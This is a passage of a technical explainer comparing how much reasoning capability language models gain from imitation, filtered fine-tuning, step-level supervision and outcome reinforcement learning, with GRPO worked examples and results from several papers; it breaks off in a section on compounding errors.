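# How much capability comes from imitation, filtered sampling, step-level supervision and outcome reinforcement learning

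## The training methods and what makes a comparison fair

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but solves problems unreliably. Post-training then makes it more likely to do what people want, such as answer mathematics problems correctly or write code that runs.

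In post-training, developers can train a model to copy good solutions, train it on those of its own attempts that pass a program's check, reward each intermediate step that a judge approves, or reward only the final result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that rewarding final results raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method is expensive because it uses many attempts per problem, so researchers want to know how much of its effect the other methods can deliver. A fair comparison would change the method and keep everything else the same, but this can't be done perfectly because the methods use different resources, such as written solutions, model attempts and judgments of individual steps.

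### Two tasks

A language model writes one token at a time. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, describe this as a chain of decisions. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy: a rule that gives probabilities to the next action in each state. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

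$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or last action.

A problem from *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives an example of a short rollout. The task is to take the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and give the median, using the lower of the two middle values if there are two. The multiples are 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. Their squares, reversed, are 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. A 4-billion-parameter base model typically wrote about 550 tokens when it solved a problem of this size. A verifier, meaning a program or model that scores an attempt, only has to compare the last integer in the attempt with the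 stored answer.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to fix bugs. The prompt describes a real fault in a software project. On each turn the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as searching the files, opening one or changing a line, and the computer returns the command's output. The rollout ends when the model signals that it is finished or reaches 100 interactions. The verifier then runs the project's tests and gives 1 if the repaired code passes and 0 otherwise. The number of steps or turns in a task is its horizon. The number puzzle has a horizon of one turn, which contains hundreds of tokens, while untrained models in the bug-fixing setting usually stopped within about 40 turns. Each command affects what the model sees later, so if it opens the wrong file on turn three, it sees different text on every turn after that.

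Some methods also need a stronger model, called the teacher. The model being trained, called the student, learns from the teacher's solutions or probabilities. Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter coding model to teach students with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training data is on-policy if the current student produced it, and off-policy if it came from any other source, including an older version of the student.

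### The methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard form of imitation, trains the model to predict the tokens of example solutions. For the number puzzle, someone supplies a worked solution and training raises the probability of each of its tokens. The model gets a correction at every token, but only in states that the author of the solution reached. Over long tasks, the model's own small errors can carry it into states that no example covers.

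Best-of-n involves no training. The model produces n answers and a verifier picks the one with the highest score. This is easy for a bug with a good test suite, since one can generate sixteen patches, run the tests on each and submit one that passes. If nobody knows the answer to a mathematics problem yet, the verifier has to be another model or a vote among the answers, and either can be wrong. The model also has to generate n answers for every new question.

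Filtered fine-tuning, which papers usually call rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), moves that computation into training. Chaudhry sampled 192 attempts at each training problem from the base model, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and fine-tuned the same model on what remained. The method needs no teacher, but it can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. It also favors easy problems. In a set of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, 595 of the 7,961 attempts kept came from the hard third.

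Expert iteration repeats filtered fine-tuning in rounds, and each round samples from the newly trained model. Chaudhry's version used three rounds, with 64 attempts per problem in each. A model that improves in round one solves some problems it never solved before, so round two has new successes to train on.

Step-level supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. In the number puzzle, a judge can approve the squaring and reject a wrongly reversed digit string. In bug fixing, it can approve the choice of file before any patch exists. The judge may be a person, a program or a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score intermediate steps. Developers can use the scores to choose among finished attempts or as rewards during training. Training that rewards each step without regard to what happens at later steps is called myopic.

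Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) trains the model on its own attempts with a reward that depends only on the final result. The model also learns from failed attempts, since training lowers the probability of what it did in them. Real systems seldom use an outcome reward alone. DeepSeek-AI, for example, gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers.

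### One formula for all of them

Li and colleagues write these training methods as a single objective. Each update looks for the parameters that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_s,\; a \sim p_a}\big[\, w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big] - \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

Each method collects contexts $s$ from some source $p_s$ and actions $a$ from some source $p_a$, gives each pair a weight $w$, and raises the log-probability of the actions in proportion to their weights. The last term is an optional penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. During an update the contexts, actions and weights are fixed, and only the log-probability changes. The methods differ in where the contexts and actions come from and what the weight is.

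| Method | Contexts from | Actions from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | teacher | teacher | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | the model before training | the model before training | 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt, otherwise 0 |
| Expert iteration | the model from the previous round | the model from the previous round | 1 or 0, as above |
| Step-level supervision as a reward | current model | current model | a score for the step |
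| Outcome RL | current model | current model | advantage: how far the final result beats a baseline |
| On-policy distillation | current model | current model | log-probability under the teacher minus that under the student |
| DAgger | a mix of student and teacher | teacher | 1 |

Li and colleagues supply the rows for SFT, outcome RL, on-policy distillation (where a teacher grades the student's own tokens) and DAgger (where a teacher writes the correct action for states the student helped to reach). They also say that discarding failed examples amounts to putting a success indicator into the data, which gives the rows for filtered fine-tuning and expert iteration. Best-of-n has no row because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

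It may seem odd that maximizing a reward should come down to a weighted form of copying. The reason takes two lines. Expected reward is the sum over all possible outputs of probability times reward, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

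Training on sampled attempts, with each one's log-probability weighted by its reward, moves the model toward higher reward on average. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change that average direction, because probabilities sum to one, but it reduces the noise and gives failures a negative weight.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no constant, the weights are the same as in filtered fine-tuning. On a fresh batch of the model's own attempts, the first updates of filtered fine-tuning and the simplest outcome RL therefore point in the same direction and differ only in scale. After that, filtered fine-tuning reuses the same successes several times, while outcome RL discards its attempts and samples new ones from the updated model. The difference between the two methods is smaller, and depends more on details, than you might expect from their names. Li and colleagues say they do not claim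 the algorithms are identical.

### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the outcome RL algorithm in most of the relevant experiments. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. One update works as follows.

1. The current model produces a group of $G$ attempts at one prompt. DeepSeek-AI used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update; Chaudhry used 8 attempts at each of 8.
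2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token of attempt $i$ receives the weight $A_i$, and the update raises or lowers its probability accordingly. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its old value in one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

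If three of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.484. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Some implementations divide by the group size minus one, which gives 1.21 and −0.72 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards among the things that affect the quality of the estimate.

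If only one of the eight attempts is correct, the division gives it an advantage of 2.65, about twice that of a correct attempt in the group with three correct. If seven are correct, the single failure gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

A group provides no training signal when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Every reward then equals the mean, which is 1 if all succeed and 0 if all fail, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero.

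How often a group is uniform depends on the model's chance $p$ of solving the problem. For a group of eight, the probability is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Before training, Li and colleagues' larger student fixed 2% of the bugs in a held-out set. If its chance were 2% on every bug, 85% of its groups would be uniform. On Chaudhry's mixed problems, uniform groups made up 26–29% of groups in the first 25 updates and 61–70% in the last 25. In effect, GRPO concentrates training on problems that the model sometimes solves.

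### What an experiment can hold fixed

A comparison of two methods can match them on five things:

- the base model, including its size and any earlier fine-tuning;
- the training prompts and the verifier;
- the number of rollouts;
- the compute, which one can count in training tokens, optimizer steps or GPU-hours;
- the tuning effort, meaning how many learning rates and other settings the researchers tried for each method.

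The base model and the prompts are the easiest things to match, but they are also the most often mismatched, because it is tempting to compare two released models, one trained by imitation and the other by RL. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) avoids this by training an SFT model and an RL model from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same dataset. The two still learn from different information, since SFT receives a full written solution for each problem and RL receives a score for each attempt.

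Equalizing one of the remaining items can make another unequal. On his mixed set of 100 problems, Chaudhry gave filtered fine-tuning and GRPO 19,200 rollouts each. Filtered fine-tuning could train only on the 7,961 that passed the filter, which took 1,992 optimizer steps and 15.9 million tokens. GRPO trained on all 19,200, in 300 steps and 23.0 million tokens. On the easy set, filtered fine-tuning used more tokens than GRPO, 47.2 million against 12.4 million, because nearly three quarters of the attempts passed the filter and it went over them eight times. To equalize the tokens, he would have had to change the rollouts or the number of passes over the data, which he had tuned. For a third set, he kept only the 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved. Removing the other 27 and the attempts at them left filtered fine-tuning with 14,016 rollouts, while GRPO still used 19,200.

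Counting the tuning runs can also change a compute comparison. Chaudhry tried nine settings of filtered fine-tuning on each of three problem sets but ran GRPO with one published recipe. On the mixed set, training with the best filtered fine-tuning settings took 7.0 GPU-hours, the rejected settings took another 22.1, and GRPO took 27.1. Filtered fine-tuning therefore used about a quarter as much compute as GRPO if the search is excluded, and slightly more than GRPO if it is included. Neither figure includes the compute used to sample attempts before fine-tuning.

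The mismatch in training data is often larger for agents. Li and colleagues trained their SFT baseline on teacher solutions from a pool of 2,338 repair tasks. They trained their GRPO baseline on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, chosen so that groups of attempts would contain both successes and failures. Both baselines use the same base model and surrounding software, but any gap between them still mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the data.

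A reasonable standard is to use the same base model, prompts, verifier and number of rollouts, and to report the compute used. Researchers should tune the weaker method at least as hard as the stronger one, choose settings using problems outside the test set, and repeat runs with different random seeds. They should still be cautious about small differences. When Chaudhry evaluated the same trained model on a different machine, its accuracy changed by up to 2.3 points.

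### Three common distortions

An untuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Across Chaudhry's nine settings, filtered fine-tuning on the mixed set scored from 57% to 67% on 100 validation problems. Some of that spread is noise, but a careless choice could lower the score by ten points, about as much as the gaps he later found between methods. His first recipe also failed to train the token that ends an answer, so the models ran on, the length limit cut off up to 36% of their validation answers, and he had to restart the sweep. Had he missed the error, he might have reported those results as a weakness of the method.

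Formatting effects are harder to spot because most tests use a small program to extract the answer from the model's text, and a model can gain points by learning to write its answer where that program looks. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) twice scored the stored outputs of released models from before and after RL, once with extraction programs from public code and once with a neutral program that accepts an answer wherever the model states it. On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the gain from RL was 30.6 points with one public extractor and 9.8 points with the neutral program. Over four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, trained with rewards for mathematics and tested on general multiple-choice questions, 82% of the apparent gain came from format. But the format gain was close to zero with two of the public extractors on free-form mathematics, where the models already put their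 answers in the expected box before RL. It was also almost zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe.

Researchers can also measure the effect of formatting directly by running RL with a reward for format alone. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses such a run as a control, and so does Chaudhry. If the format reward produces most of the full method's gain, the model has mostly learned how to present its answers.

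Length limits can distort a comparison against RL. Models trained with outcome RL tend to write longer answers, and an answer that hits the limit scores zero. With a limit of 4,352 tokens, Chaudhry's GRPO models hit the limit on 7.6% of their answers on the main test after training on the 73 selected problems, against 3.1% for filtered fine-tuning. GRPO led by 10.9 points. In the worst case for GRPO, counting all of its cut-off answers as wrong and all of the filtered model's as right, the lead shrank to 7.8 points. When Chaudhry doubled the limit and generated the answers again, the lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and from 3.0 to 11.5 points on a set of harder problems. The limit matters during training too. DeepSeek-AI doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in a run, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

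### Pass@k and the recovered share

Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of k succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt has an 81% chance over sixteen. In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of k attempts includes a correct one, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. They then average this over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a sampled attempt. Pass@n is the score best-of-n would get with a perfect verifier, so it is an upper limit on what picking among n answers can achieve.

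A method can raise pass@1, the accuracy on one attempt, without changing pass@k at large k. This happens when training makes the model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. Evidence that a method teaches new abilities must therefore include both measures.

To put different methods on one scale, one can divide each method's gain over the base model by outcome RL's gain over the same base model. The quotient is the recovered share:

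$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{base}}{\text{outcome RL} - \text{base}}$$

If the base model scores 40%, the method 55% and outcome RL 60%, the method has gained 15 of RL's 20 points, so its recovered share is 75%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a recovered share of 90.5% for a base model that uses the RL model's preferred token at about 4% of positions. Because this procedure needs the finished RL model, the share measures how concentrated RL's changes are and does not show that they can be obtained with less compute.

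The ratio depends heavily on the measure. The table below gives the ratio for Chaudhry's models on the mixed problem set. Greedy accuracy is the score when the model always takes its most probable token. The pass@64 figures come from 100 of the 300 test problems.

| Measure | Base | Filtered fine-tuning | RL, format reward only | Outcome RL | Share: filtered | Share: format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
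| Greedy accuracy | 67.3% | 69.6% | 63.7% | 78.8% | 20% | −31% |
| Accuracy of a sampled attempt | 42.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% | 77.1% | 34% | 51% |
| Pass@64 | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.0% | 96.3% | none | none |

A format-only reward, which ignores whether the answer is right, recovers half of the gain from outcome RL on sampled attempts, but the model trained with it falls below the base model on greedy accuracy. Its numbers are rough because they come from a single run. In the last row, outcome RL scores below the base model, so there is no gain to calculate a share of. Dividing anyway would credit filtered fine-tuning with 100%, because both methods lost the same 1.7 points.

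A tiny positive gain causes the same problem. On Li and colleagues' main benchmark, GRPO raised their smaller student's accuracy from 11.2% to 11.6%, while SFT raised it to 22.9%, giving a recovered share of 2,925%. That share is useful only as a sign that GRPO barely worked there. Sampling error alone can produce a gain this small, since the standard error is nearly 3 points at 40% accuracy on 300 problems. Lyu faced the same problem with shares of a format gain, and counted only comparisons in which the lower end of the 95% interval for the gain was at least 2 points. Lyu also summed the gains before dividing, so that a near-zero gain could not dominate the result.

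The share of the gap that a method recovers also depends on the starting point. Chaudhry reports that expert iteration recovers about 30% of the gap between filtered fine-tuning and GRPO. The same run recovers 27% of the gap between the base model and GRPO, which is the gap defined above. The two figures are close only because filtered fine-tuning scored almost the same as the base model on those problems.

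## Imitating written solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write the loss for SFT, the quantity that training minimizes, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts $x$ with written solutions $y$. Each solution token adds the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the model to the loss, so a token with probability 50% adds 0.7 and one with probability 1% adds 4.6. The update then raises the score of the written token and lowers the scores of all the alternatives.

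During training, the text before each token, $y_{<t}$, always comes from the written solution, so it never contains the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model tends to reverse 256 as 625 in the number puzzle. A correct solution contains the correct reversal, 652, and continues from there. Training on it raises the probability of 652, but gives the model no practice at continuing after writing 625 or at detecting the error.

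The loss also gives every solution the same weight, whether it is elegant, clumsy or wrong. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used an automated grader to check its training solutions. The grader accepted only 53.6% of them, but the rest counted just as much in training. The loss doesn't separate wording from substance either. If a sentence opens with a word the model found unlikely, that word adds more to the loss than a digit the model was unsure about, even if the model's own opening would have worked equally well.

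### Copying people

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) compared imitating human players with learning from self-play. They trained two networks with the same architecture for DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players on an online server. The other started from random play and played against itself, learning to predict the winner and the moves chosen by its look-ahead search. The human-trained network predicted professional moves better and played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

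That experiment had advantages that language models lack. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, and a program can play millions of them. Language models also can't practically start from random play, since pretraining is itself imitation of human text. The closest equivalent is to train copies of one pretrained model on solutions to the same problems, changing only who wrote the solutions.

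Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of several small models on human solutions, correct model-written solutions and wrong model-written solutions. For the MATH competition problems, they sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model, and kept one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. A 2-billion-parameter student scored 17% on 500 test problems after training on the human solutions and up to 23% after training on the model-written ones. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 19% and 23%. Fine-tuning on the human solutions was no better than prompting, because the students already scored 17% and 19% before fine-tuning when the prompt included four worked examples.

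The smaller student scored higher even after training on wrong model-written solutions than after training on human-written ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many valid steps, and that model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself. Consistent with the second explanation, training loss started higher on human solutions, and paraphrasing them with a language model improved the results. Correctness still mattered on Countdown, a harder task that involves combining a few given numbers to reach a target. Three students scored 16–21% there after training on wrong solutions and 34–38% after training on correct ones. The margins on MATH are also small, and the scores are the highest test accuracy each run reached, which inflates the results for all methods.

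Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) make a stricter comparison in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 olympiad-style problems and write out their thinking in detail, then revised the solutions three times. One revision added headings such as "But wait...", another added special cases, and the last put the steps in the order a solver might discover them. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model on each version and tested it on 256 recent competition problems. They also collected solutions to the same 50 problems from an ordinary instruction-following model and from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long exploratory solutions with checks and changes of direction.

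| Source of the solutions | Examples | Accuracy per attempt | Majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, worked examples in the prompt | none | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| People, four versions | 50 | 3.9–5.5% | 10.9–15.2% |
| People, last version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| Ordinary model, with and without editing | 2,499–4,953 | 11.1–12.4% | 14.5–15.8% |
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

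Training on the human solutions gave the model about the same accuracy as prompting, while training on 50 solutions from the reasoning model more than tripled its accuracy. Length doesn't explain the difference, as the human solutions averaged 2,700–3,200 tokens and the reasoning model's averaged 3,400. Stock phrases don't explain it either. After Du and colleagues deleted the ten most common ones, such as "but wait", the trained model still scored 18.7%. They suspect that the human set was too inconsistent because several people wrote it. They also note that people write up a solution after finding it and tend to put conclusions before the steps that led to them.

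Fifty solutions are too few to judge human examples in general, and earlier work got better results from people who showed their working. In *REL* (2024), GPT-4o mini improved far more from detailed human solutions than from the official AIME solutions. In *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023), the original MATH solutions gave worse results than a set with finer steps. Human and model solutions also differ in more than style: *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) pairs them for 4,895 problems and finds that they often reach the same answer by systematically different strategies. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that closeness to the student model's own way of writing matters more than surface correctness.

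### Small sets of teacher solutions

In early 2025 two groups showed that imitation needs few examples when the teacher is a reasoning model. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions.

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model solve them. They dropped questions that either of two smaller models could answer, then drew 1,000 from the rest across 50 subjects, favoring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, up from 26.7% before fine-tuning. It scored 56.7% when the software stopped it from finishing and added "Wait" to its reasoning, which made it continue and sometimes correct itself.

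In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a student on solutions to only 817 problems, which they selected from tens of millions for difficulty and variety. They collected solutions from people and from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, kept those with correct answers, and chose among them for clear structure, explanation at the difficult points and frequent checking. The student reached 57.1% on AIME 2024.

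| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s1*: none | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| *s1*: selected | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| *s1*: random choice | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| *s1*: whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| *LIMO*: none | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| *LIMO*: selected | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| *LIMO*: OpenThoughts, solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
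| *LIMO*: NuminaMath, conventional worked solutions | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

The two groups measured the same untrained model at 26.7% and 16.5%, so rows are comparable only within a group. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the selected 1,000 and the whole pool runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, which does not rule out a real benefit from more data. The NuminaMath result is clearer. Training on 100,000 conventional solutions made the model worse on both tests.

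Ye and colleagues argue that the student already has the mathematical knowledge and that a few good examples show it how to use that knowledge. Their best evidence is that the same 817 examples brought Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture but weaker pretraining on mathematics and code, to only 10.0% on AIME 2024. They also sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five quality grades, and training on the top grade beat training on the bottom grade by about 15 points. Higher grades also led to longer answers, so the grade may partly be a proxy for length.

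Du and colleagues found a similar pattern at a smaller scale. Twenty examples were enough for their student model to outperform a much larger non-reasoning model. Ten problems with five solutions each worked as well as 50 problems with one each, and 50 solutions with wrong answers worked as well as 50 with right ones. These results fit better with the student picking up a way of working, such as trying several approaches and checking the result, than with it learning new mathematics, which fewer problems or wrong answers should have hindered.

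### From 36,000 examples to 2.2 million

More data keeps helping, at least for smaller student models. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They built seven training sets, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and trained on each until accuracy stopped rising.

The first four sets had one solution per problem and grew by adding problems. Adding 16,000 mathematics problems between the third and fourth raised accuracy by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025. The later sets also added solutions per problem. The last one kept about the same problems as the one before and had nearly twice as many solutions to each, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 8 points. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues fitted

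$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

to the seven results. Here $z$ is the average accuracy over two mathematics and two programming tests, $x$ the number of problems and $y$ the number of solutions per problem. After rescaling both logarithms to the same spread, they obtained $a = 4.83$ and $b = 2.64$. More problems thus helped more than more solutions, but the rescaling means that neither number is a gain per doubling. The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.989$), which isn't surprising with seven points and three coefficients.

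Accuracy also rose with repeated passes over the same data, leveling off at the fifth or sixth. This differs from Du and colleagues' result that extra problems add nothing, but their sets had only 50 examples. A few dozen examples may be enough to get a large model to use the long style of reasoning, while a smaller model may need many thousands to use it well.

Liu and colleagues then applied GRPO to their best student, with rewards for correct answers and for programs that pass tests. They compared the gain with that from an earlier run of the same RL recipe, which had started from DeepSeek-AI's weaker 7-billion-parameter student. Both students had the same base model and teacher. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems, here in two versions.

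| Test | Weaker student, before and after RL | Stronger student, before and after RL | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5% → 69.0% | 62.0% → 72.6% | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0% → 53.6% | 48.4% → 64.8% | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6% → 51.8% | 48.8% → 57.2% | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1% → 44.1% | 43.8% → 52.1% | 9.7 | 8.0 |

RL raised both students' scores by 8 to 16 points, so it could still improve them after they had imitated a strong teacher. It usually helped the weaker student more, and in a separate comparison of students trained on the fifth and seventh sets, the gap on AIME 2024 shrank from 6.6 to 1.6 points. But the stronger student stayed ahead on all four tests, and its lead grew on AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues conclude that RL can do little to close the gap when the starting models differ a lot.

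The gain from RL also depended on the number of attempts allowed. On AIME 2025, RL added 8.3 points at pass@8 but only 1.2 at pass@128, so the student could already solve most of these problems occasionally. Liu and colleagues point out that AIME answers are small whole numbers, which a student may guess by luck given many attempts. On the newer programming set, where a program has to pass tests, RL still added 5 points at pass@128.

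None of these runs applied RL to the base model without imitation first, so they measure what RL adds after imitation but not how far RL alone would have gone.

### What the student inherits

DeepSeek-R1 learned its way of solving problems through outcome RL, so a student model that imitates its solutions benefits from that training without repeating it. The 7 GPU-hours used to train s1 exclude the compute used to train its teacher, and the compute for AceReason-Nemotron's imitation stage likewise excludes DeepSeek-R1's training.

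The main confound in comparisons between imitation and RL is that the teacher may itself have been trained with RL. If a student copies such a teacher and reaches 90% of the score that RL would have given it, the result shows that what the teacher learned through RL transfers well through written text, but not that imitation could have produced the same knowledge without RL. The same caveat applies to DeepSeek-AI's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model gained more from copying DeepSeek-R1 than from its own RL, and to the scores of SWE-Lego, a software repair system trained only by imitating a stronger model's attempts.

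The extent of the confound isn't always clear. Muennighoff and colleagues say the developers of QwQ-32B-Preview, the teacher that did so well for Du and colleagues, did not disclose their method. Ye and colleagues mixed human and model solutions, so their scores can't be credited to either alone. The confound can even enter before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of MiMo-7B, a competing model, included a large amount of text from an advanced reasoning model in its pretraining data, so an RL-trained model had already shaped its "base model".

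Gemma-2-27B-IT, the teacher in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, avoids this problem because it came out before the first reasoning models. Training on its solutions still worked better than training on human ones, but only by 4 to 6 points on MATH, much less than the gains in s1 and LIMO. Du and colleagues' human solutions are the most direct test of what copying people can add to a pretrained model, and they added almost nothing. But Liu and colleagues' student was still improving at 2.2 million examples, and none of these experiments trained on detailed human reasoning at close to that scale.

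### Where copying fails

A teacher's solutions can be too long or too difficult for a small student. When Du and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter students on the same examples that had worked for the 32-billion-parameter model, the smaller students did no better than the non-reasoning baseline. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long solutions and do better when trained on shorter ones. The 32-billion-parameter student's accuracy instead rose from 19.7% to 22.3% as the average example grew from about 2,400 to 7,900 tokens.

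Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student did learn from long solutions, but it trained on hundreds of thousands of problems, and it seems to have learned to write longer solutions than it could use well. Their first RL stage limited answers to 8,000 tokens. The average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. But after the next stage, which had a 16,000-token limit, the model reached 56.7%, while a model that had skipped the 8,000-token stage stalled at 51.8%. Liu and colleagues conjecture that DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too long and complex for the student to reproduce, and that the tight limit forced it to find a more compact version. Supervised Reinforcement Learning, which rewards a model for each step that resembles an expert's, also addresses problems that small models fail to learn by copying.

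Imitation is also limited by the teacher, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match those of the text it copies, including the errors. When Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training, accuracy on AIME 2025 without the "Wait" technique rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. In *FLAMES* (2025), changing the model that wrote the solutions cut a 7-billion-parameter student's MATH score by 7.1 points, while changing the model that wrote the problems cut it by 1.5. The student scored higher on grade-school problems with the new solution writer, however, so the better teacher can depend on the kind of problem.

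Selecting correct solutions can loosen this limit a little. Du and colleagues drew 512 attempts per problem and kept a correct one, so their examples included problems that the teacher solved less than 30% of the time. Students have still tended to score lower than their teachers. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0%, while a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 1,000 of its solutions scored 50.0% and DeepSeek-AI's own student of that size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 49.6%. The strongest imitation-only model in Liu and colleagues' comparison was OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, whose developers had built a set of 3.2 million long solutions. It scored 61.2% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on AIME 2024. AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, which was trained with RL after imitation, scored 64.8% and 72.6%.

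## Why errors grow when a model learns from someone else's attempts

A small error in copying the teacher at one step can make a student model do much worse over a whole task. If a model opens the wrong file while fixing a bug, it has to choose its next command based on text that appears in none of its training examples. Li and colleagues call this covariate shift, where a model trains on states the teacher reaches but then acts in states it reaches itself. A mistake there can take the model further from its training examples and lead to more mistakes, an effect known as compounding errors.

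The theory comes from robotics and game playing, where researchers call SFT behavior cloning. Its main results were proved more than a decade ago and still hold wherever their assumptions do. More recently, researchers have studied how often those assumptions fit real systems.

### How a 1% error rate can spoil a third of a task

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. A task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the teacher. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's average chance of choosing a different action from the teacher's, measured in states that the teacher reaches. Then

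$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The reasoning is simplest for a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state.

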